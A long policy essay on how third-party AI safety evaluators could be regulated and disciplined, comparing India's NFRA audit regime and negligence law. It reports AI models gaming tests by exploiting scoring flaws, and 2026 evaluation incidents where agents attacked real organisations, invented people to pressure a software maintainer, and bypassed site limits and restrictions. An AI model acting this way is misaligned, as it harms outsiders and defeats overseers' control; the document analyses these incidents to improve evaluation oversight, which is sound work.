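| Standards board and government tests | Public bodies | Taxpayers for government tests; non-industry funders for standards; developers for shared tools | A board that takes no industry money | The government, for its own staff; unclear for outside institutions | It has no choice of tester if the law makes the tests compulsory |

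## How unsettled are the standards for AI safety evaluations?

Anyone who oversees AI auditors will have to judge their tests. Evaluators broadly agree that documenting a test means stating its purpose in advance, recording the settings, keeping the logs and reporting how uncertain the result is. They agree much less on how hard to push a model, whom to compare it with, or how bad a result must be to cause concern, and these choices can reverse a test's conclusion.

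### Two evaluators, one model

Suppose a developer asks whether its new model would seriously help a novice make a dangerous virus. Nobody can safely test that directly, so evaluators use harmless problems that require similar skills. Meera and Tom, two competent and honest evaluators at different organisations, each give the model 100 problems.

| Choice | Meera | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Problems with photographs of failed experiments | Written planning problems |
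| Tools and computing budget | An ordinary chat window | Literature search, code and a large budget |
| Attempts | One | Three, of which one must be right |
| Scoring | Every essential step must be right | A gap that a novice could fill is acceptable |
| Comparison group | Expert virologists, who solve 45 | Novices with internet access, who solve 20 |
| Threshold for concern | The model matches the experts | The model doubles the novices' score |
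| Model's score | 30 | About 94 |
| Conclusion | No serious help | Serious help |

The model has a 60% chance of being right on each attempt at Tom's problems. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or about 6%, which is how he gets 94%.

Both can defend their choices. Meera uses photographs because she thinks novices mostly get stuck during lab work, while Tom thinks few would get that far without a good plan. Tom allows three attempts because a terrorist could ask three times. Meera would reply that a novice wouldn't know which of the three answers to believe. Her comparison with experts shows whether the model could replace an expert adviser, while Tom learns what it adds to a search engine by comparing it with novices.

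Tom and Meera could disagree even if they ran the same test. Suppose 2 in 100 novices succeed at a laboratory task without the model and 6 in 100 succeed with it. Tom points out that the model tripled the success rate, and Meera points out that 94 in 100 still fail. Which of them is right depends on how many people would try to make the virus and how much harm one success would do, and no test of the model can measure those two things.

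### Tools and computing budget

Tom's tools could explain much of the gap. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations*, published in May 2026, calls the software around a model a "harness". The harness gives the model tools, keeps track of earlier steps and may let the model retry after a mistake.

Changing the harness can greatly change a model's score. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on an ARC Prize benchmark with the minimal harness that ARC Prize gives every model, and 99.9% with a different one, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* explains a similar jump by the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of games. The benchmark's harness deleted the oldest messages once a conversation passed 175,000 characters, so the model lost some of what it had learned. OpenAI changed the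 settings so that the model kept its earlier reasoning and the useful parts of a long conversation.

Test scores also depend on the computing budget. When the UK's AI Security Institute raised the budget in a hacking test from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the top of the range. OpenAI concludes that evaluators should report a score that is still rising as the result for that budget, not as the model's limit. It also wants them to consider the expected cost of each success. If a model succeeds on only 2% of attempts and each attempt costs $50, a success costs about $2,500 on average, which many criminals could afford.

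OpenAI advises evaluators to match the harness to the claim. An evaluator who wants to know what a model could do should use the strongest credible harness, and one comparing two models should use the same harness, or the same fixed set of harnesses, for both. By this standard, Meera's chat window is too weak to rule out serious help, though it might show what an ordinary customer would get.

The advice is sensible, even though OpenAI is one of the companies under evaluation. A developer looks better if evaluators use a strong harness on benchmarks where it wants a high score and a weak one on tests for danger, but OpenAI recommends strong setups for both. It doesn't specify when an evaluator may stop. It says the budget should be what "a capable user would reasonably use", but that would be very different for a student and a government laboratory.

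### How many attempts?

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Google researchers, shows how much a model's score depends on how its attempts are counted. The researchers gave 18 models 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times. From these answers, the researchers estimated how often a model would get all sixteen answers right if it answered each of the four variants four times.

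The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts, but on average they got all sixteen answers right for only 85.8% of the groups. When one right answer in sixteen was enough, all five scored 100%. Small differences between models also grew when all sixteen answers had to be right. For example, Claude Opus 5.5's gap behind GPT-6.2 Astra widened from 6.6 percentage points on single attempts to 29.4.

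The right way to score repeated attempts depends on the question. Someone trying to build a weapon may need only one good answer, so it makes sense to count any success when testing whether a model could help them. A safeguard has to work every time, because even if it blocks 99% of independent attempts to get round it, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting through at least once.

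However, attempts at the same question are often not independent. The weakest model Kelly and colleagues tested, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, was right on 68.7% of single attempts. If its attempts had been independent, it would have answered about 99% of the questions correctly at least once in four attempts. The actual figure was 83.6%, because it kept failing the same questions. Tom's 94 is therefore probably too high. He should have counted the problems the model solved in three attempts, though even a score of 65 would have been well above his threshold of 40.

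### Who marks the answers?

An evaluator also needs a reliable answer key, which even experts can get wrong. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, gave five AI agents 50 unpublished physics problems collected from specialists. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra, got 49 right. The researchers had at first marked several more of its answers wrong, but when they went back to the specialists, they found subtle errors in the specialists' solutions. The specialists corrected these, and Astra's answers turned out to be right.

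These were calculations with numerical answers, which makes them easier to check than most biology problems. Without rechecking, the researchers would have reported a lower score and attributed their own experts' mistakes to the model. In a test for dangerous abilities, an error like that would make a model look safer than it is. Chandra and colleagues also ran the full set only once per agent and warn that another run could produce different scores.

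Questions that people can easily solve have similar problems. Kelly and colleagues started their final audit with 251 groups of such questions and discarded 115, nearly half, for faults such as ambiguous wording, wrong reference answers and variants that changed the task.

A second difficulty is how to score an answer that the model reached by a shortcut. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete at a given level of reliability, measured by how long the task takes a person. Its first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. Reviewers then found that some of the successes came from exploiting flaws in the tests, and without those the estimate fell to about 6 hours. METR produced three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol and considered none of them robust. METR (2026) reported that the result depended heavily on its scoring choices. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6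 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* reports that counting the disputed runs as successes pushed the estimate above 270 hours.

Refusals are also hard to score. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer 1.6% of the time in Kelly and colleagues' test, and counting these refusals as failures lowered its consistency score from 67.4% to 63.0%. That is fair in a test of everyday usefulness, since the questions were harmless. It would be a mistake in Meera's test, because a model that refuses may know the answer and give it to someone who gets past the safeguard. Models may also behave differently when they can tell they are being tested.

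### A trial with real novices

Meera and Tom could avoid some of these arguments by watching novices work in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that did this with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in 2025, they worked on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use leading AI models as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without their usual safety filters.

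The main measure was whether a novice completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). There was no sign that AI helped people finish, but the trial was too small to rule out that it did. The researchers had expected success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. They calculated that, with so few successes, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

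Two careful analysts of the same experiment could disagree about whether AI had a significant effect on novices' success at growing cells, one of the three central tasks, depending on whether they counted all the novices or only those who attended most sessions. Among all 153 novices, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without. The p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if AI made no difference, was 0.059, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. Among the 128 who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, and the p-value was 0.025, below the cut-off.

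Counting everyone is usually safer, because people who drop out may differ between the two groups. Counting only regular attenders shows how novices who persist perform, and a terrorist might well be persistent. The researchers planned their main measure in advance and published both results, so readers can see that nobody picked the more convenient one. The researchers also tested four tasks separately, which makes a low p-value more likely to occur by chance. A common correction would divide the cut-off by four, to 0.0125, and then neither result would be significant.

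When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. This result is reassuring if the threshold for concern is a tripling, but inconclusive if it is a doubling, because 2 lies inside the range. Hong and colleagues say there is no consensus on how much help to a novice is meaningful.

They also warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case. Many novices may not have got the best out of the models, and 40% of those with AI never uploaded a picture for it to analyse. The models are now more than a year old. A regulator could ask for a trial like this before every major release, but it would delay the release by months, and developers might have a better model before the results came out.

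### The standards so far

Some existing standards cover conduct, others cover measurement, and others cover how a company manages AI, but none settles the dispute between Meera and Tom.

- ISO/IEC 42006 is an international standard that ISO (2025) published in July 2025. It governs the conduct of firms that certify AI management systems, meaning the procedures a company uses to handle the risks of its AI. The contents list from ISO includes conflicts of interest, staff competence, records, audit time and the withdrawal of certificates. All of this looks ready to enforce, and accreditation bodies can already assess certifiers against it. But a certificate concerns the company's procedures, and a company with excellent procedures can still build a dangerous model.
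- ISAE 3000, a general standard for assurance work outside financial audits, also governs conduct. It separates the party responsible for the thing under examination from the one who measures it, the one who commissions the work and the practitioner. These roles could apply to AI now. BABL AI's *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, from a firm that audits AI, argues that only the AI-specific content is missing. That content is the hard part, because it includes the measurement rules.
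- The EU's voluntary code of practice covers all three areas. Its measurement rules require evaluations to have internal validity (the test supports its own result), external validity (the result holds outside the test) and reproducibility. A regulator could enforce reproducibility fairly easily by having a second team rerun the test on the same model. External validity is much harder, because it is what Meera and Tom disagree about.
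- Evaluators' own codes mostly govern conduct, such as Apollo's rules on fees and METR's on confidential information. Many are specific enough to enforce, but only the evaluator enforces them. On measurement, evaluators have been more tentative. In early guidelines on how to draw out a model's abilities, METR (2024) described its recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only".
- NIST AI 800-2, a voluntary draft from CAISI, the US government's testing body, governs measurement. It covers benchmarks that a computer can run and mark. CAISI asked for comments by 31 March 2026, and researchers sent it their findings on how reliably AI agents perform in Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). The rules on reporting are the closest to ready, but NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes consistent practices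 as "only beginning to emerge".
- NIST AI 800-3, introduced in NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, concerns the statistics of measurement. NIST used 22 models and three benchmarks to show how evaluators can state their uncertainty more accurately. A regulator could already require a margin of error, though it would be premature to insist on one statistical method.

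The US government has two newer measurement projects. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that NIST will grade models in selected areas on exclusive test data. This could eventually help to check an evaluator's results, but it is a testing service and sets no rules for auditors. The White House finished a voluntary testing framework in August. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reports that it had disclosed neither the document nor the measures it would use, so nobody could fairly hold an outside auditor to the framework.

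The widest international agreement on measurement comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government bodies whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and Japan. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (July 2026) gives outside evaluators advice that is often specific enough for others to check whether they followed it. It recommends running each question several times, comparing a sample of the automated scores with human scores, and recording the exact version of the model.

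They should also keep the questions they use to improve a test separate from those they use for the final score. Suppose Tom tries thirty wordings of his instructions on all 100 problems and reports the best result, which will be partly luck. He should instead choose the wording using 70 or 80 of the problems and report its score on the rest. The Network calls failing to separate the questions one of the most common and consequential mistakes, and an inspector could spot it from the logs.

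The Network's advice deliberately leaves out the hardest parts: building new tests, testing safeguards, measuring a model's tendencies, studying how much a model helps people, and interpreting the results. It refers readers elsewhere for guidance on some of these. OpenAI likewise leaves open how outsiders should test for misaligned behaviour. Brundage and colleagues' AI Assurance Levels grade how thorough an audit is, but Meera and Tom could not learn from them which comparison group to use.

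Members of the Network are still debating more basic matters too. UK AISI's list of open questions includes what evaluators should do first when money is short and how flexible a standard report should be. According to UK AISI, Canada's institute argues for as much openness as possible, while withholding details that could help someone build a weapon or let developers train their models on the test. Under that policy, Tom could publish his budget, scoring rules and threshold, but perhaps not his 100 problems. Meera could not fully check his score without the problems.

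## Can an AI auditor be disciplined before the standards are settled?

Suppose Meera tests a model for biological risk through an ordinary chat window and reports that it gives novices no serious help. Two years later, a disciplinary body decides that she should have used a larger budget and better tools, as another evaluator did, and bans her for gross negligence. She could reply that no rule required those tools and that many competent evaluators would have tested the model as she did. Her defence relies on the legal principle of fair notice, which holds that people should be able to find out what is forbidden before anyone punishes them for it.

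India's disciplinary charges would give an AI auditor very little notice of what counts as misconduct. One of them covers departures from "generally accepted audit procedure", but AI evaluators have not yet agreed on a procedure. Gross negligence and insufficient information are not much clearer, because both depend on what a careful auditor would have done. A body that filled these gaps case by case would be inventing rules and applying them to finished work. It would also be judging with hindsight. The NFRA typically issues an order five to six years after the accounts in question, and by 2032 almost any evaluation from 2026 will look primitive.

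The public would suffer too. If Meera loses her livelihood over a chat window, other evaluators will copy Tom, even those with good reasons to think he is wrong, and the research that might have settled the dispute will never happen.

This is a good argument against punishing Meera, but it doesn't excuse an evaluator who invents trials, because nobody needs a rule about chat windows to know that inventing data is wrong. Each charge therefore has to be judged separately.

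### The Indian charges applied to AI audits

The charge of concealing a material fact (clause 5) applies easily to AI evaluators. Suppose an evaluator learns that a developer tested an older version of its model than the one it is about to release, and that the developer's safety report omits this. The omission is material because any reader of the report would want to know about it. As in India, the hard part is proving what the evaluator knew.

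The charge of failing to report a known misstatement (clause 6) mostly carries over to AI evaluators. If a developer claims that its filter blocks 99% of dangerous requests, and the evaluator has seen logs in which it blocked 80%, the evaluator has to report the discrepancy. But if the figures differ because the developer and the evaluator count different requests as dangerous, they are disagreeing about measurement.

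Clauses 7 (lack of due diligence) and 8 (insufficient information) separate clear failures from debatable choices in AI audits much as they do in accounting. An auditor who signed a report without opening the logs would breach both, but one who ran three attempts per question when a rival would have run ten might not.

Clause 9, on accepted procedure, is nearly useless for now. It could cover the few practices evaluators agree on, such as recording the exact version of the model, but not the choices Meera and Tom disagree on.

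None of these five charges directly covers a hidden conflict of interest or a deleted log, so a body overseeing AI auditors would have to add charges for both. It could then sort the charges by the kind of standard each one needs.

| Standard needed | What the body could punish |
|---|---|
| A conduct standard | Hiding a conflict of interest, making a false statement, withholding a finding, destroying records |
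| The auditor's own published method | Running fewer trials, spending less or scoring differently than promised, without telling readers |
| An agreed measurement standard | Choosing the wrong tools, comparison group, number of trials or threshold for concern |

Holding auditors to their own published methods largely solves the problem of notice, because they wrote the rules themselves. The FRONTIER Act applies the same idea, as it would revoke the licence of an organisation that seriously departs from its plan. But an auditor can promise very little. A firm that commits only to "test the model appropriately" can hardly violate its plan. The law could require every plan to state the budget, tools, number of attempts, scoring rule, comparison group and threshold, but let the auditor choose them.

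Auditors also need to be able to change an audit while it is under way. Brundage and colleagues want them to follow a standard process but pick their own methods and adjust the scope as problems emerge. An evaluator who notices halfway through that the model is cheating should change the test, so the offence should be hiding the change rather than making it.

### One audit, six allegations

Suppose an evaluation firm called Ridgeway publishes a plan in March 2027 for testing whether a new model can break into well-defended computers. In May it reports that the model cannot. A year later, a disciplinary body alleges that:

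- Ridgeway's lead evaluator owned $80,000 of the developer's shares and told nobody;
- the report claims that staff read the records of all 400 attempts, but they opened only 60;
- the model succeeded four times, and Ridgeway left this out after the developer objected;
- the plan promised 100 million tokens per attempt, but Ridgeway ran short of money and used 10 million without telling readers;
- Ridgeway gave the model none of the hacking tools that a real attacker would use;
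- Ridgeway left the test machine connected to the internet with nobody watching, and the model broke into a real company's server.

The body could punish the hidden shareholding if a rule already required evaluators to disclose such interests. The rule could be one sentence long. If it covered holdings of any size, nobody would have to argue about whether $80,000 is enough to sway an evaluator.

It could also punish the claim about the records. Ridgeway might reply that an AI model had summarised the other 340, and that everyone in the field now works this way. But the report claimed that staff had read them, and a reader could reasonably care about the difference. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's first search of its test records for security incidents, which relied on AI agents, missed a set of records containing a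 further incident.

Ridgeway should have told readers about the four successes and explained why it excluded them. It may have had a decent reason, for example that the model had exploited a flaw in the test and not a weakness in the target. Experts might disagree about that, but they don't have to settle it to fault Ridgeway for the omission. Some readers would find even a 1% success rate alarming, since an attacker can keep trying. Brundage and colleagues note that outsiders usually can't tell whether anyone softened or withheld negative findings. If the developer has a contractual right to remove details, the auditor should at least be free to disclose that something relevant is missing.

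Ridgeway's own plan is enough to establish misconduct over the token budget, because Ridgeway cut the planned budget tenfold without disclosing it. The cut is plainly material, since the UK's AI Security Institute found models still improving at 100 million tokens. If Ridgeway had disclosed the cut, the test would have been just as weak, but readers could have discounted the result and there would have been no misconduct. A cut to 98 million tokens would be too small to pursue.

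The missing tools raise the same problem as Meera's chat window. Ridgeway announced its choice in advance and kept to it. OpenAI's published advice is to use the strongest credible set-up for this kind of question, but one developer's advice is not a generally accepted procedure. The body could publish a criticism, but it could not fairly impose a ban for the choice of tools alone.

Ridgeway, however, reported that the model *cannot* break in, when at most it had tested whether the model would do so unaided. To decide whether that was misconduct or just a mistake, the body would need some way to judge experts against other experts.

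### How negligence law judges experts

Courts have had to judge doctors on questions where the profession had not settled on a standard. In the English case of *Bolam* (1957), a patient suffered hip fractures during electroconvulsive therapy. His doctor had not given him a muscle relaxant, and doctors disagreed about whether the drug's dangers outweighed its benefits. The judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if he follows a practice that a responsible body of doctors accepts as proper, even if other doctors would do something else. The jury found for the hospital. India's Supreme Court has since adopted the same test.

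This test would protect Meera if respectable evaluators really do work as she does. It would probably also protect Ridgeway's decision to test without tools, since an evaluator might sensibly do that to compare several models. But it would be much harder to find a responsible evaluator who would infer from testing without tools that a model can't break into a computer at all, so Ridgeway might well lose on its conclusion.

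A later English case, *Bolitho* (1997), added that the experts' opinion must have a logical basis, so a practice is not acceptable merely because several professors defend it. This requirement is important in AI evaluation, where the "responsible body" might be a few dozen people who know one another and hope to work for the same developers.

Even so, a test based on what professionals do is weak when the whole profession is careless. An American court faced this problem in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two barges sank in a gale off New Jersey while being towed by tugs that had no working radio to receive the weather forecast. Few tug companies supplied radios at the time, so the owners could point to common practice. Judge Learned Hand held them liable anyway, because an entire trade can be too slow to adopt a cheap and available precaution.

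AI evaluators had their own version of this in 2026.

### A duty to test safely

On 28 July 2026, security staff at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed data leaving one of its test systems through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The institute had run a hacking exercise on a simulated network 122 times, using several models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 actions against real people and organisations across ten of those runs. In the worst case, an agent based on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. The institute found no resulting harm, but admitted that several cases had come close to causing it.

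The models had not escaped; AISI had deliberately given them open internet access to see what a capable attacker could do, and had switched off the developers' filters. It did not monitor the runs live or tell the agents to leave outsiders alone. AISI calls the open access and disabled filters "common practice in frontier AI evaluations". That would be a respectable defence under *Bolam* but a poor one under *The T.J. Hooper*, because live monitoring was available. AISI concedes that it had once judged the risk acceptable and was too slow to reconsider as models improved.

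Irregular, a commercial firm that builds hacking tests for Anthropic, had a different failure. It ran exercises in which the model was supposed to have no internet access but did, because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. Checking the connection beforehand would have taken almost no effort. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that its models broke into the systems of three real organisations. In one exercise, the invented target shared its name with a real company's website, and the model extracted credentials from that company's systems and gained access to a database holding several hundred rows of real data. In another, the model published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January, in tests built by Irregular.

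Anthropic then asked every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to commit to a set of practices, which Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes. By default, the test runs in a sealed environment with no internet access, and the evaluator verifies the seal beforehand. The evaluator also:

- lets the model try to escape under close supervision before the real test;
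- confirms that the task can be solved, because models given an impossible task tend to look for a way round it;
- tells the model what it may and may not touch;
- monitors the run live and stops it if the model goes out of bounds.

This list is already close to being a conduct standard. An inspector could check each item from the logs without judging what the model's score means. But developers should not write the rules under which a public body punishes their assessors, so a neutral party would have to adopt the list first.

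Developers need the same duty. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes milder incidents in the company's own work. Claude ran commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, bypassed restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on what it could fetch. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic judged the impact minimal, and *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company cut off live web access for internal evaluations. A body with power only over outside auditors could not have acted on any of these incidents. In the Irregular case, it could have punished Irregular but not Anthropic, which had wrongly told the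 model in its prompt that it was offline.

Evaluators should have a duty to contain and watch the model by whatever means they can defend, but a flat ban on internet access would go too far. Real attackers use the internet, so a test without it may understate what a model can do, and deciding how much realism to give up is partly a question of measurement. Anthropic allows exceptions if it and the evaluator can reliably detect and stop a model that goes out of bounds. The institute now requires its staff to justify internet access each time. By October, open access was no longer standard in its hacking tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

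Ridgeway could therefore be punished for its unwatched test in 2027, and could not plausibly claim surprise. It would be wrong to ban the institute or Irregular retrospectively for 2026, when much of the field had not yet grasped the danger. Restraint is also practical, because the institute and Anthropic found and published these incidents themselves, and would have had less reason to do so if a ban were likely to follow. The heaviest penalties should go to evaluators who hide an incident or let it happen again.

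### Accountants argue about their standards too

Financial auditors have not settled all their own rules. The NFRA and the ICAI have been in dispute for more than two years over SA 600, the Indian standard on relying on another auditor's work.

Suppose a Kenyan firm audits the pump-maker's subsidiary in Nairobi. The pump-maker's own auditor, the lead auditor, gives an opinion on the whole group's accounts. SA 600 allows the lead auditor to rely on the Kenyan firm's work, subject to safeguards. According to NFRA minutes published by the accounting network RSM, the ICAI issued this standard in 2002 and has not updated it since, although the international version has changed twice. The IAASB, which publishes the international version, says the latest one applies to financial periods beginning on or after 15 December 2023 and strengthens the duties on planning, scepticism and communication between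 the auditors.

The NFRA punished auditors before a better standard was in place. CAalley's *ICAI, NFRA differ on auditing biz groups* (2025) reports that the NFRA found in several disciplinary orders that lead auditors had not followed the safeguards "in letter and spirit". An NFRA circular on TaxGuru lists typical failings: lead auditors had barely spoken to the subsidiaries' auditors, had not noticed that the number of subsidiaries in the accounts differed from the number in official filings, and had not questioned the use of unaudited figures. The NFRA's chairperson cited Reliance Capital and Coffee Day among the groups whose audits had gone badly wrong.

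In September 2024 the NFRA published a stricter draft that would make the lead auditor responsible for the whole group audit. The central bank and the securities regulator agreed in principle that the standard needed revising (Chitravanshi, *NFRA issues revised audit standards to address deficient quality*). The trade magazine The Accountant reported that the ICAI asked the NFRA to stop. The ICAI feared that the change would concentrate work in a few large firms, according to the Independent Directors Databank (2024). The fear is reasonable, because a lead auditor who must answer for a subsidiary's audit will prefer to give it to its own network. The ICAI also has many members in small firms, so one would expect it to raise this objection.

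Eight of the NFRA's members voted for the stricter version, and the three from the ICAI voted against. The NFRA sent it to the government in November 2024 with 33 other standards and proposed a start date of 1 April 2026, according to Board Stewardship's *MCA Reviews Global Audit Norms To Increase Group Auditor Responsibility*. In December 2025 the ICAI approved a rival version. It would let the lead auditor inspect the other auditors' records and carry out its own checks, but the lead auditor could still rely on their work and would not be solely responsible.

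The start date passed without a decision. ANI's *NFRA Chief Declines Comment on Rajesh Exports SEBI Submission* (2026) quotes the NFRA's chairperson, Nitin Gupta, as telling reporters in July 2026 that the proposals had gone public "a long time back". The Rajesh Exports case has since drawn fresh attention to the issue, and Board Stewardship describes the ministry as still reviewing the NFRA's version. The ministry does not seem to have adopted either version by early December.

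A regulator can discipline people under a standard it considers inadequate, provided it enforces only what the standard already requires. If the pump-maker's auditor lists two subsidiaries when official filings show three, neither version of the standard would excuse the error. But if the auditor applied every safeguard and then relied on the Kenyan firm, a ban for not flying to Nairobi would enforce a rule that India has not adopted. The NFRA has come close to enforcing such a rule. In its minutes, it complains that lead auditors tend to "rationalize their actions" under SA 600, and in its circular it tells them to read the standard together with their wider legal duties. The circular gives fair warning for later audits, but an auditor who signed before it was issued could object to a strict reading.

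The comparison is limited because Indian accountants are arguing about whether to replace SA 600, a written rule that everyone must follow in the meantime, while Meera and Tom have no such rule. The SA 600 example therefore supports disciplining auditors under an imperfect standard only if that standard already exists.

### Punishing too early or too late

Early discipline could freeze the methods of a young science. Once one evaluator has lost its licence for using weak tools, the rest will use whatever tools the disciplinary body approved of, even after better ones appear. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024), in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards*, argue that fixed standards for AI audits go out of date so quickly that writing them can do harm. They point out that ChatGPT changed its underlying model and then gained the ability to handle images in under a year, so a safety standard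 written for the original would soon have missed much of what mattered. They want a permanent board to keep revising the standards. But a board may not be enough, since India has two bodies working on auditing standards and still uses the 2002 text of SA 600.

Waiting also carries risks. Six companies are due to hire outside auditors by the end of December 2026, and customers, investors and officials will start to rely on the reports whether or not anyone can punish an auditor for a bad one. Manheim and colleagues warn of "safety washing", in which an audit makes a company look safe without making it any safer. A two-week test with a reassuring conclusion would have this effect. Evaluators may take many years to agree on tools and thresholds, and if regulators wait for them, a firm that fabricates its trials could stay in business throughout.

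Regulators can punish auditors for lying, hiding conflicts of interest or leaving tests unsupervised without freezing evaluation methods, because no promising method depends on these practices. They can also hold auditors to their published plans, as long as auditors may openly change them. These charges could begin once the rules are written and evaluators have had a few months' notice. Charges over tools, comparison groups and thresholds should wait for a rule on measurement, which should expire after a year or so unless it is renewed. Evaluators with a better method should be allowed to depart from that rule if they explain why.

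This leaves a gap for an auditor who publishes a weak method, follows it exactly and reports the results truthfully. Developers who want an easy audit will look for such a firm. Until there are measurement rules, the main protection is that anyone can read the published method and see how weak it is, but that won't help readers who look only at the conclusion. A disciplinary body could still act in extreme cases, using the test from *Bolitho*. If an evaluator just asked a model whether it was dangerous and reported the answer as evidence of safety, no expert could logically defend that, and the body could punish the evaluator without a settled standard.

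## Which parts of the Indian design would carry over to AI auditors, and which would need changing?

Nobody seems to have tried the NFRA's design on AI auditors. The comparison and staged scheme below are therefore inferences from facts about the NFRA and AI auditing, except where a named source makes the proposal.

### What would carry over

The NFRA is a public body, created by statute, that stands outside the profession it disciplines, and this arrangement would suit AI auditing well. AI evaluators need an outside regulator even more than accountants do, because there are so few of them. If other evaluators judged Ridgeway, the firm accused over its hacking test, one of them might have recently worked with its staff and might soon bid against it. The regulator should also be separate from any government institute that tests models. Britain's AI Security Institute hires from the same small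 pool of people, and after its own accident in 2026 it would be poorly placed to judge a rival's.

The power to demand the audit file would carry over too. For an AI audit, the file would hold the test plan, the prompts, the logs and the messages between evaluator and developer. The developer's own usage records matter just as much, because an evaluator that invents trials can't edit them. The NFRA rarely has such a convenient second record to check the file against. A body overseeing AI auditors should be able to demand the developer's records in a routine inspection, without first suspecting misconduct.

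Published orders with reasons would do more good in AI than in accounting, because evaluators have few other ways to learn what conduct is acceptable. The body would need to keep old orders up to date. In July 2020 the NFRA fined an accountant 5 lakh rupees and barred them from audits for five years. The published copy of that order, NFRA (2020), opens with a note about a Delhi High Court order. Without such notes, an evaluator who won an appeal could lose work for years because of an overturned order.

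Each audit should also have a named person responsible for it. Brundage and colleagues expect several organisations to share many AI audits, and want a lead auditor to take responsibility for the whole audit. Otherwise, a biologist who wrote the questions and an engineer who ran the model could blame each other. The law should also state explicitly that it covers anyone who reviews the lead auditor's work. India's law does not, which has kept the NFRA in court.

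For AI auditors, the lighter sanctions in India's pending Bill, such as warnings and compulsory training, would be more useful than the NFRA's present choice between fines and bans, because most early offences will probably be minor and committed by people who have never worked under such rules.

Evaluators would also need a right of appeal to an independent tribunal, and the oversight body should have different people inspect, charge and judge them from the first day. Dey reports that the ICAI has asked the Indian government to let auditors settle NFRA penalties. Settlements could spare a five-person evaluator a year of legal costs, but the body should still publish the facts the evaluator admitted.

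### Fines when there is no fee

An Indian audit firm's maximum fine is ten times its fee. METR takes no funding from AI companies, so ten times its fee would be zero. If METR lied in an audit, the most the NFRA could impose would be the minimum fine for firms, which is 5 lakh rupees (less than $6,000) in ICAI's text of section 132. A commercial evaluator that charged $600,000 for the same audit and told the same lie could be fined $6 million, roughly a thousand times as much.

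Basing the fine on the cost of the audit, whoever paid, would be fairer. Suppose a non-profit spends $400,000 of its donors' money on staff for an audit and uses free tokens worth $200,000. The base would be $600,000, the same as for the commercial firm. A fine of ten times that would close most charities, so the law should also cap the fine at a share of the evaluator's yearly spending. The cap would almost never lower a large consulting firm's fine, but with a cap of 5%, a non-profit that spends $10 million a year could owe at most $500,000.

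This would require the body to check evaluators' accounts and put a price on donated tokens, and the fine would come out of money that donors gave for research. The fine might not deter much either, because a non-profit is more likely to soften a finding to keep its access to a developer than to earn a fee. A published order and a ban on the person responsible would probably deter it more.

### Bans when there are few auditors

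The NFRA had issued about 103 debarment orders by April 2025, according to Chawla (2025), though Taxscan later counted only 85. Indian companies can still find auditors despite these orders, but AI developers might not be able to if their auditors were debarred. In late 2026 METR had a team inside Anthropic and an agreement with OpenAI, so if METR alone had been banned, both companies would have lost an outside evaluator.

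When a large auditor disappears, most of its clients can end up with the few large firms that remain, as happened with Arthur Andersen. Andersen was the fourth-largest accounting firm in the US, with about 2,400 public companies as clients, when a grand jury indicted it on 7 March 2002 for destroying evidence about its client Enron. It broke up within the year. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, traced 1,085 of those companies to their new auditors for its study *Public Accounting Firms* (2003) and found that 938 had gone to one of the four remaining large firms. Of the 86 clients with more than $5 billion in assets, 85 did so. Smaller firms lacked the staff, technical expertise and international reach to compete for these large clients.

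Andersen was convicted, but the U.S. Supreme Court overturned the verdict in *Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States* (2005). The trial judge's instructions had not made clear that the jury could convict only if Andersen knew it was doing wrong (eDiscovery Law, *Supreme Court Overturns Arthur Andersen’s Conviction for Destroying Enron-Related Documents*, 2005). The ruling came too late to save the firm, which had been gone for three years.

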